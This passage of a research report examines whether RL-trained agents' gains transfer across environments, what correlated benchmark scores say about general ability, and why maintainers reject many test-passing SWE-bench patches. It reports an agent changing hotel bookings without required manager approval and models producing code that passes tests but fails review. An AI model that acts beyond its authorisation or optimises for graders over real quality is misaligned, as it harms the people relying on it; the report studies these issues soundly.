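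SWE-bench Pro, whose format matched the training, showed the smallest gain. The largest was on SWE-Marathon, where a model spends hours building a complete system. Surge AI ran the model there in a harness it had not trained with. It gained 20 points, but that means only that it solved five of 20 tasks instead of one. The pooled results from the three independent sets of tasks released after the data collection give stronger evidence. If the training had no effect, a pooled difference this large would arise by chance about four times in 1,000.

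Many of the untrained model's failures were near misses. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks models to add features to existing programs, its median failed attempt passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, it overlooked one of 20 written requirements, put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. On a SWE-Marathon task, the trained model had to write a file decompressor with no existing program to check it against, so it first wrote a compressor to make its own test files.

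These are good engineering habits, and the model used them on work much longer than anything in its training. The reward also encouraged them. An attempt that met 3 of 12 requested checks scored 0.25, while one that met all 12 but broke something that had worked before scored 0. Coding benchmarks similarly combine a written specification with hidden tests. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of transfer between coding benchmarks, but weaker evidence of how well the model would serve users who can't say exactly what they want.

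### Smaller gains and some losses

Researchers who don't sell environments have found less transfer. Xi and colleagues trained small Qwen models in each of five simple environments and tested them in all five. The table shows how many points the 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost, by training environment (rows) and test environment (columns).

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
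|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shop) | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA (questions and a search engine) | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld (household) | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. A smaller version, with 3 billion parameters, gained 50.7 and 3.3. Training carried over to harder tasks much better than to new environments. When the larger model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose by 60.1 points.

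Two results in WebShop show how training in one environment can help or hurt in another. The untrained model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar. Training on SearchQA taught it to search for the key details, which also worked in WebShop. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the model trained on it came to rely on that list. WebShop doesn't provide one, and the model's score there fell from 28.59 to 10.25.

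Transfer also depends on the test environment. Scores in BabyAI rose no matter which other environment the model had trained in, by about 10.6 points on average. Scores in ALFWorld fell slightly on average, perhaps because ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens" and doesn't indicate what went wrong.

Xi and colleagues also trained models in several environments one after another. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft did about as well in each as models trained only in that environment. Developers can apparently add environments one at a time without the model losing much of what it learned earlier, which fits the view that labs buy skills separately. But this doesn't show that a skill learned in one environment works in another.

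Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) got a worse result with Llama 3.1 8B in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained it separately in WebShop, ALFWorld, a simulated laboratory called SciWorld, and a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban. In the version of the experiment covering all four environments, training raised the score in the environment used for training by an average of 36 points. All 12 scores in other environments fell, by an average of 4.4 points.

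Differences between the starting models may explain part of the disagreement. Xi and colleagues began with general-purpose chat models, which could improve in almost any environment simply by learning to issue valid actions. Liu and colleagues' model had already been trained to imitate attempts in three of the four environments, so it had less to gain from basic practice and could lose more of what it had learned.

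Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* that agents trained by imitation or RL performed worse, to varying degrees, when the requests, tools, tool responses or subject changed. *State2State* (2026) reports that RL on tasks in the simulated laboratory helped agents little in ALFWorld, although the two worlds work in similar ways.

Transfer seems easier when the environments are familiar and only their combination is new. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes training models of three sizes on workflows of up to 14 tool calls that span several environments. All three improved on workflows combining environments that had never appeared together in training. The two larger models also improved on workflows of 24 to 28 calls, while the smallest got worse at longer tasks late in its training.

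### What makes an environment useful elsewhere

Liu and colleagues' results don't fit Surge AI's view of realism, which implies that lifelike environments should produce more transfer than artificial ones. SciWorld's tasks resemble ALFWorld's household chores far more than they resemble a box puzzle, yet the model trained on the puzzle scored 13.0 percent in SciWorld and the one trained in ALFWorld scored 10.0. Both had scored 18.0 percent before training, so both got worse, but the model trained on the puzzle declined less.

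Liu and colleagues suggest that two other properties matter more: how much information the model must read at each step and how much planning a task requires. This is plausible, but it rests on four environments, and they call the evidence indicative. They measure planning by the average length of an attempt, which hardly differs between SciWorld (43.5 steps), where training did the least damage to performance in other environments, and ALFWorld (42.0 steps), where it did the most.

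Their evidence about the amount of information is better because they changed that amount directly. In half of the practice attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the model saw, such as a wall's color or a monitor displaying a shopping page. Averaged across three training environments, the drop in scores in other environments shrank from 5.1 points to 2.8, while scores in the training environments changed little. Eight of the nine scores in other environments were still lower than before training, so the method reduced the damage but didn't produce much transfer.

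In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) compared real and invented training material more directly. They trained small models to answer questions by searching, using either 55,000 real questions about Wikipedia content or 55,000 questions about fictional people. A program generated the fictional articles from templates, along with questions such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?" The scores measure how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

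On three benchmarks built from the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia as the real training material, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters averaged 30.8 before training, 52.2 after training in a fictional world and 56.7 after training on the real material. Fictional training therefore produced more than four-fifths of the gain that real training did. On three benchmarks built from later editions, fictional training did better than real training for the Qwen models, while real training still did better for the Llama and Phi models, but by a smaller margin than before.

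Training on real-world data probably taught the model, in part, to rely on remembered facts. Kabra and colleagues used two benchmarks with the same structure, one about real things and the other with invented names. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 8 points higher on the real version before training and 11 points higher after training on real-world data. After training on fictional data, the gap disappeared. The training and the tests used much the same search interface, so this is evidence of transfer to new facts and documents, not to new tools.

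Making an artificial environment more complicated doesn't necessarily help. In one variation, Kabra and colleagues added conditions to the questions, such as asking for a friend whose hobby is reading. A rare hobby matched only a few people, so the model could find the right article by typing in the whole question. It stopped breaking questions into steps, which it needed to do on the real benchmarks, and did worse on them.

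Environments can also be useful because they are harder than reality. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training agents in environments that a language model simulates. Plain simulation barely helped, and the score on Toolathlon fell from 32.4 to 31.5 percent. When the simulator was also told to inject errors and return partial results, the kind of problem GPT-5.2 had struggled with in Surge AI's shop, the score rose to 36.1. On MCPMark, another test of tool use, it rose from 21.5 to 33.8. The Qwen team says the plain simulator's responses weren't faithful enough, so the instructions may have helped by making the simulation more accurate as well as harder.

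The Qwen team also trained one agent with a live search engine and another in invented worlds whose search results deliberately left out part of the answer. On WideSearch, which asks for tables of facts gathered from the web, the agent trained in invented worlds scored 50.3, and the agent trained on live search scored 45.6. Real search results often contained enough information to answer a training question, so the agent trained on them learned to open fewer pages. The agent trained in invented worlds learned to open more, which helps it fill in a complete table.

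Generated tasks can produce gains as large as those from expert-written ones. Training on the expert-written tasks in *Corecraft*'s shop raised GLM 4.6's score on τ²-Bench Retail by 7.4 points. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, reports a gain of 9.8 points on the same test after RL on about 2,000 tasks in synthetic environments. The starting models were different, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but realistic, expert-written tasks are evidently not required for a gain of that size.

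Whether skills carry over to other environments seems to depend on the training tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), RL on a broad set of generated agent tasks substantially improved results on three tool-use benchmarks, while RL limited to code and search did not. In Surge AI's experiment, training on office tasks seemed to help with coding, but DeepSeek's result suggests that training on code may not help much with office tools.

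These experiments suggest that agents do better in other environments when their training environment gives them a lot to sort through and no easy shortcut. Realistic environments may often have both properties, which would explain Surge AI's results even if realism itself is not the cause.

### How much of the gain carries over

A rough measure of what a model loses on the way to a new environment is the share of its gain that carries over:

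Share carried over = average gain on outside tests / gain on new tasks in the training environment

| Training | Gain in training environment | Average gain outside | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated computer shop | 11.4 points | 5.2 points | 45% |
| Office tasks | 17.5 points | 5.4 points | 31% |
| Each of five simple environments, 7B Qwen | 41.5 points | 3.4 points | 8% |
| Each of four simple environments, Llama | 36.3 points | −4.4 points | None |

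Surge AI's environments score far higher on this measure mostly because its models gained less in training. The outside gains in the first three rows are all between 3 and 6 points. Surge AI trained very large models for a single pass, while the small models were trained until some had nearly mastered their environments. A small model's first few points may well transfer as readily as a large one's, and most of its later points may come from learning details of that environment. Five points may also be harder to gain on one benchmark than on another, so the shares are only approximate.

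Even in the best result in the table, less than half the gain carried over, which supports the critics' premise that what agents learn mostly stays in the environment where they trained. The agents largely kept general ways of working, such as searching for the key details, reading every requirement and testing before stopping. The habits that didn't carry over often relied on a convenience of the training environment, like BabyAI's list of actions.

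### Another benchmark or real work

These outside tests differ from the training in subject, tools and software, but all their tasks are still designed to be graded, and the scores usually leave out how long the work took and how tedious it would be to review. The gains may therefore extend only to other graded tasks.

As a simplification, split the gain on an outside benchmark into W, which would also appear in ordinary work, and G, which comes from being better at graded tasks:

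Gain on outside benchmark = W + G

Suppose a model trained on office tasks gains 5 points on a coding benchmark. W could account for all 5 points or none of them. Testing on more outside benchmarks makes it less likely that the gain depends on one test's tools or subject, but it can't separate W from G as long as both raise scores on every benchmark. W could even be negative. If the model has become worse at asking what an unclear request means, W might be −1 and G 6.

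The difference matters because people don't use agents the way these benchmarks test them. *Corecraft* cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68 percent of the agents in use took ten or fewer steps before a person intervened. In a Toolathlon task, the agent works alone for about 20 turns. Users who intervene more often than that may care more about whether the agent stops at the right moment and explains what it has done than whether it can finish a long task alone.

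Transfer matters less to a company whose work closely resembles the training environment. *ThinkingBox* (2026), by Tuhin Kundu and Mirco Milletari of Microsoft, describes an agent that handles travel bookings. In 15 of 20 attempts, it changed a hotel room without the manager's approval that company policy required. After RL on tasks outside the benchmark, it left the booking alone in all 20. It also passed 107 of 507 tasks in every one of 20 attempts, up from 38. That improvement would be valuable even if it helped only with travel bookings, provided real customers behave like the simulated ones.

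A company could measure W by randomly assigning real requests to the model before or after training, without telling users which version they had. It would compare how much of the work people accepted, how long they spent correcting it and whether the problem came back. A gain on those measures would include improvements that nobody had thought to put in a rubric. None of these experiments made that comparison.

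## What correlated benchmark scores show about general ability

Transfer experiments compare a model before and after training, but researchers can also look for general ability by comparing many models across many benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If a single broad ability explains this, practice on test-shaped tasks is probably a minor influence on scores. But scores can also be correlated for other reasons, and the statistics that describe the correlation don't identify its cause.

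### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose five models take three benchmarks and get these invented scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| E | 50 | 40 | 55 |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relationship. Here the correlation is 0.8 between mathematics and code, 0.8 between mathematics and law, and 0.7 between code and law.

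Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the scores that preserves as much as possible of the variation among the models. The analyst first converts each score into standard deviations above or below the benchmark's average, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. The best weights for this table are 0.59 for mathematics and 0.57 for each of the others. Model D is 0.71 standard deviations above average in mathematics and 1.41 above in code and law, so its score on the first component is:

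0.59 × 0.71 + 0.57 × 1.41 + 0.57 × 1.41 ≈ 2.03

Model E scores 1.64, so D ranks first even though E is better at mathematics. This one number per model captures 84 percent of the variation in the table. A second component, which contrasts code with law, captures another 10 percent.

If p benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share is:

(1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

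Factor analysis adds an assumption about where the scores come from. With one factor, it treats the standardized score on benchmark j as:

score_j = λ_j × g + u_j

Here g is the model's level on the common factor, the loading λ_j is how strongly benchmark j depends on that factor, and u_j is everything specific to that benchmark, including luck and quirks of format. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.96 for mathematics and 0.84 for both code and law reproduce the three correlations. With these loadings, the common factor explains about 77 percent of the variation in the table. The first principal component explains more, 84 percent, because principal component analysis has no separate term for what is specific to each benchmark.

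A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many benchmarks. Its size depends partly on which benchmarks the analyst includes. If eight of twelve benchmarks measured the same skill and the other four measured an unrelated one, the first principal component would account for two-thirds of the variation, even though it would reflect only the skill shared by the eight.

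### Spearman's g and the first studies of language models

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single hidden quantity, g, was responsible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of their variation. Psychologists still disagree about why the scores correlate. Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, so two tests would correlate when their samples overlap, even without a single underlying ability. Others have suggested that separate abilities strengthen one another as a person develops.

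*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two early attempts to apply these methods to language models. In one, Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models released between June 2021 and January 2023 and found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modeling. Comprehension correlated with both reasoning (0.51) and language modeling (0.43), and the average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56. With so few models, the fit fell short of the usual standard in social science.

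In a much larger sample of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor on which every test loaded, accounting for 66 percent of the variation, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialized knowledge. They had expected separate factors like those psychologists find in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit with them.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. Parallel analysis, a common choice, keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. Looser rules keep more, and one study that used them found eight factors among 60 models.

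### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the idea of a general factor into a single score for each model. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, since old benchmarks become too easy and new ones didn't exist when older models came out, so an ordinary average would be misleading. The index instead estimates the models' capability and the benchmarks' difficulty together. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay critical of such scales, gives the formula:

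score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 1, a model scores 73 percent when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 27 percent when it is one unit below.

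This allows comparisons between models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, and α is 1 for both. An old model scores 73 percent on the easy one, so it is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. A new model scores 50 percent on the hard one, so it is equal to that benchmark's difficulty. A third model was tested on both. It scored 95 percent on the easy one, which is three units above its difficulty, and 27 percent on the hard one, which is one unit below. The hard benchmark is therefore four units more difficult than the easy one, and the new model is three units ahead of the old one.

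The gaps between models on this scale depend on the assumed curve. The essay points out that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well and would change the size of the gaps, though the broad picture would stay much the same. It also argues that adding many hard coding benchmarks gives coding more weight in the scale, so a model that is particularly strong at coding seems to improve sharply in general capability. The essay suggests that a similar effect may explain part of the index's apparent acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models arrived along with many new reasoning benchmarks.

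The formula assumes a single ability, so the index is evidence for one only if it predicts models' scores well. Burnham reports that its predictions match the actual scores very closely. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (The page's notes on method swap these two figures, apparently by mistake.) Because the correlation is only slightly lower across categories, the general factor is unlikely to be just one skill counted many times.

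### The component that tracks Claude

Burnham also ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the index, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. The science test GPQA Diamond had the largest weight, 0.30, and SWE-bench Verified had 0.23.

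In parallel analysis, the second component was borderline significant and the later ones appeared to be noise. The second component gave positive weights to benchmarks where a model acts as an office worker, operates a computer or plays a factory-building game, and negative weights to two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this component, which Burnham named "Claudiness", were all Claude models, from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

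Claudiness roughly matches Anthropic's priorities, but it may have been temporary. The analysis dates from late 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview has since done extremely well on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It is unclear from the scores whether Anthropic closed the gap in mathematics by training specifically on it or the model's general ability improved enough to do the task.

The missing scores are another reason for caution. Burnham estimated them from the most similar models, which could make the data look more orderly than a complete table would.

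### Unrelated skills that rise together

A general factor can appear even when no general ability exists. Suppose developers release models at a steady rate over two years and test each one on twelve skills, and work on one skill never helps with another. Customers want all twelve skills, so the developers work on all of them, and every score rises by an average of 2 points a month. Each score also varies independently around that trend with a standard deviation of 8 points.

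Over two years, the trend spreads the scores evenly across 48 points, which gives a variance of 48² / 12 = 192. The independent variation adds 8² = 64. The correlation between any two skills is the share of the variance that they have in common:

192 / (192 + 64) = 0.75

By the earlier formula, the first component then accounts for:

(1 + 11 × 0.75) / 12 ≈ 0.77

Analyzing these scores would yield a general factor that accounts for 77 percent of the variation, more than Ilić and Gignac found. Subtracting the monthly trend first would remove the correlations, and the first component would then account for about one-twelfth of the variation.

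Epoch AI warns that its own correlations depend on models' release dates. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other tests. The obvious next step is to remove the trend over time and see how much correlation remains.

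### What remains after adjusting for date and size

Across the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed how far each model was above or below the line. After this adjustment, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77 percent of the variation. A shared upward trend therefore can't fully explain the correlations, at least for these models.

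Krakauer also tried removing the first component instead of the trend. In the original scores, unadjusted for date, the ten remaining correlations then averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. An average of about −0.25 is expected whatever the models are like, because when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, as these do, what is left for each model adds up to roughly zero. The negative average therefore gives little support to Krakauer's view that models gain one ability at the expense of another. The pattern among the correlations is more informative. The two hardest benchmarks, in mathematics and science, were still positively correlated, as were grade-school arithmetic and simple programming.

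Louis Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied many more models than Krakauer, using a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 6, 2026. The company that runs the leaderboard tests every model with the same software, which avoids differences in how developers test their own models. Zhu counted each reasoning or effort setting of a model as a separate configuration, and 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79. The first principal component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation in scores and was the only component that parallel analysis retained.

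To test how closely the general factor tracked release date, Zhu used a factor analysis with three factors, since a single factor would account for all of the common variation by definition. The first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the common variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between configurations on this factor. After Zhu subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, the first factor's share fell to 59.6 percent.

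Before collecting the data, Zhu predicted a fall of at least 15 points, and the result was 14.9. The near miss matters less than the uncertainty, since the 95 percent interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration for each of 89 models, the share fell further, by 24.1 points from 90.2 percent.

Outsiders don't know the size of most leading models. Kearns could adjust for size by studying 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning questions. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's number of parameters predicted. The first component's share of the variance fell from about 62 to 49 percent.

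Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for model size. The thesis's main evidence is a comparison of two factor analyses. In the standard one, the largest factor accounts for 72 percent of the common variation. In Kearns's preferred version, which includes model size, the two largest account for 41 and 36 percent. However, that version also rescales the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. When Kearns kept the rescaling but left out model size, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 percent, which shows that the rescaling broke up the dominant factor, not the adjustment for size. Zhu admits misreading this result when choosing the 15-point threshold.

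The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is therefore the better estimate of the effect of size, and it leaves much of the correlation unexplained. But parameter count doesn't include how much data a model trained on or how good the data was, and either could raise many scores at once.

More generally, what remains after these adjustments need not come from a single ability. Suppose that in the earlier example some companies can afford more work than others, and spread it over all twelve skills. A model from a rich company then scores above the trend on everything, and a model from a poor one scores below it. If this adds a shared variation with a standard deviation of 8 points, the results are:

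| | Correlation between skills | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 0.80 | 82% |
| After removing the trend | 0.50 | 54% |

The first row is close to what Zhu found, and a strong general factor remains after adjusting for date. Yet training one skill still doesn't improve the others. This is why benchmark scores look much the same in what Burnham calls the deep and contingent worlds.

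The train-before-test experiment by Guanhua Zhang and colleagues gave models equal practice, through fine-tuning, before testing them on each benchmark. The benchmarks' rankings of the models then agreed more closely. If released models differed only in how they had been prepared for each test, equal practice should have left little agreement between the rankings. The result suggests that models also have broad differences that don't come from that preparation, perhaps because pretraining covers so many subjects. But the models were fairly small and the practice was fine-tuning, so the experiment provides little evidence about what reinforcement learning adds to the largest models.

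### Do benchmarks of paid work measure something else?

Four of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's data are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work or multi-step tasks that use tools. GDPval compares models' work on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 covers command-line work, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test customer service. If academic scores were poor predictors of performance on such tasks, scores on the economic benchmarks should correlate only weakly with scores on the other eight.

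Zhu tested this in two ways. Zhu used a structural test to check whether the economic benchmarks form their own factor after adjusting for date. They didn't, because parallel analysis again kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, but so did a broad knowledge test and a harder set of terminal tasks that Zhu had classed as scientific coding. This factor also correlated at 0.67 with a factor for physics and hard reasoning, which correlated at 0.72 with a factor for academic knowledge. These results are therefore at most a hint that the economic benchmarks are separate from the others.

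In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark and estimated its scores from the other eleven in two ways. One method used only the average of the eleven scores, as a single index would. The other used three factors, which can reflect a model's particular strengths. Zhu fitted both on four-fifths of the configurations and tested them on the rest, repeating this until every configuration had been tested. The average explained 77 percent of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81 percent. Using the three factors instead of the average removed about a sixth of the remaining error, an improvement that chance would not easily explain.

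The structural test finds one dimension, while the predictive test finds useful information beyond it. The two results are compatible because a pattern too weak to pass the structural test can still improve a prediction slightly. With 96 configurations, a second component would need to account for as much variation as 1.57 benchmarks to stand out from random data, and the second component in Zhu's data accounted for as much as 0.91 benchmarks. In Kearns's sample of thousands of models, where chance produces much weaker patterns, parallel analysis kept five factors.

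The improvement also appeared with both linear methods Zhu tried, but using three factors made predictions worse with two methods based on decision trees, which predicted the economic scores less well overall. With a linear method, the three factors helped slightly more on the eight other benchmarks than on the economic ones. The extra information therefore seems to concern models' profiles in general rather than paid work in particular.

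A buyer can use a model's average score to predict its score on an economic benchmark well, and its separate scores to predict it slightly better. It is less clear how much academic tests contribute to the prediction, because when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the eleven predictors. Zhu did not try hiding all four. All twelve are graded benchmarks on one leaderboard, so their agreement does not show that any of them predicts a model's value at work.

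### Weaknesses that every model shares

Correlations describe differences between models, so they can't reveal a weakness that all the models have. In the table of five models, subtracting 30 points from every law score would leave scores between 10 and 30. All five models would be poor at law, but every correlation and every component would stay the same. If all five scored zero, the analyst couldn't calculate a correlation for law and would have to drop it.

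A skill that no benchmark tests is missing from the scores being correlated. Suppose that every benchmark gives clear instructions and that no current model reliably notices when a request is ambiguous. The scores could fit a single general factor perfectly without showing this problem. Critics of benchmark-modeled environments have this kind of weakness in mind, and strong correlations among benchmarks don't rule it out.

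Comparing models with people can expose some shared weaknesses. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) first confirmed the usual pattern, finding that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in scores among 156 models on ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models and small groups of people three tests from neuropsychology. The tests involved working out which figure completes a pattern (Raven's matrices), finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes that can't contain one, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning.

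People did much better on the Raven's puzzles as pictures (81 percent correct) than as strings of symbols (about 44 percent), while the models tended to do better with text. In the harder token game with pictures, people averaged 0.88 out of 1 without any record of their moves, while several models scored close to zero even though their input included every previous move. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when a text description was added. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people mostly have trouble remembering the state of the game, while models have trouble using information they already have.

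Results like these are hard to fit into an index that measures only one ability. In the index's formula, a test-taker with higher capability scores higher on every benchmark. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in some visual reasoning benchmarks and do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. A single scale can't place people above these models on one test and below them on the other. The essay on capability scales suggests that people's scores fit a common scale because human brains are alike, and that language models' scores fit another because the models are also alike. The two scales are only loosely related, which would explain why models' abilities look so uneven to us.

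In September 2026, researchers extended the index by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one and adding groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The formula becomes:

score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D)

Each a is how much the benchmark depends on that ability. The full version also allows for lucky guesses. The four abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. The best models ranked above every human group in scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract puzzles.

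These placements are less certain than they look, because only 6 percent of the possible scores exist. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last. Even so, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently. That more than one ability is needed is much better established than the exact positions, because it follows directly from the opposite orderings of people and models.

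### Trying an unusual benchmark

Burnham proposes testing whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill follow the general component, which would get around part of this problem. If the critics are right, scores on a test that no lab prepared for should agree less with other scores. If models improve on it in step with other benchmarks, that strengthens the case for a broad ability. But it is hard to know what models saw in training, and Burnham also suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly tend to attract attention. A collection of well-known "unusual" tests would then exaggerate models' weaknesses.

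The study by Haznitrama and colleagues comes fairly close to this test, although they didn't design it for the purpose. The models' average scores on the three neuropsychological tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, which on its face favors a broad ability. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with that benchmark average. They correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, so the picture version probably measured something real that the standard benchmarks mostly don't.

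Neither result is conclusive. Raven's puzzles and card sorting are decades old, and the picture puzzles came from a public dataset, so developers may have trained their models on similar tasks. The researchers also didn't adjust for release date, which could account for part of the 0.86.

Ten models are also too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, and the interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so a correlation of 0.6 would fit both. With fifty models, the interval around a correlation of 0.8 would run from 0.67 to 0.88, which is narrow enough to tell a strong link from a moderate one. Those models would have to come from a short period, so that release date didn't produce the correlation. The evaluators would also need people's scores on the same tasks to tell whether the models were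 all failing together.

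## Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Software is well suited to comparing benchmark scores with usefulness because programmers already have a way to decide whether code is good enough. A project's maintainers, the people responsible for it, read each proposed change and either merge it into the main code or ask for corrections. Researchers can therefore ask maintainers to judge the same work that a benchmark has scored.

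Test scores could rise much faster than the amount of software people accept and use for several reasons. Graders may not check for things reviewers want, such as readable code. Training may have rewarded models only for what graders check, so the models never learned to provide the rest. Or the code may be good enough, but the organization has too few people to review and release it. Only the training explanation supports Sutskever's and Karpathy's critique. Scores from an incomplete grader would mislead buyers even if no lab had trained on anything like the benchmark, and a shortage of reviewers would limit how much software is released even if the models wrote perfect code.

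### What the maintainers rejected

In March 2026, the evaluation group METR published a study of solutions that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches from five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they had done so for only one issue out of 27.

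Reviewers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without revealing who had written which patch. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches. METR used this as its baseline:

Adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 57.6 percent of the issues and that the maintainers accepted their patches for about 22.7 percent:

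22.7 / 0.68 ≈ 33.4

57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2

By this calculation, maintainers would reject about 42 percent of the passing patches even after the adjustment. METR describes the share as roughly half.

Some rejected patches had poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that didn't follow the project's standards, which the tests were never meant to measure. Others broke other code or didn't fix the problem, which the tests should have caught. Both kinds of rejection show that the tests were an incomplete grader, and METR's study is the most direct evidence for that explanation. Leaked answers are an unlikely cause, since maintainers should have accepted more patches from a model that had memorized the human fixes.

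The study also suggests that training can produce similar test scores but different code quality. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests, about as many as Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but METR found its code quality substantially weaker. METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that each model had a 50 percent chance of completing. Judged by the tests, this was 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judged by the maintainers, it was 2 minutes and 8 minutes. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length. Still, good test scores evidently don't guarantee good code or rule it out. METR compared finished models, so it can't tell which part of their training made the difference.

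If labs keep training models to pass tests and neglect everything else, the gap between test scores and acceptance should widen. METR calls the evidence on this trend weak. It found that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

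METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer normally revises a patch after the maintainers comment on it. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the agents look worse. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model dates from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different today.

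### Grading what a reviewer would check

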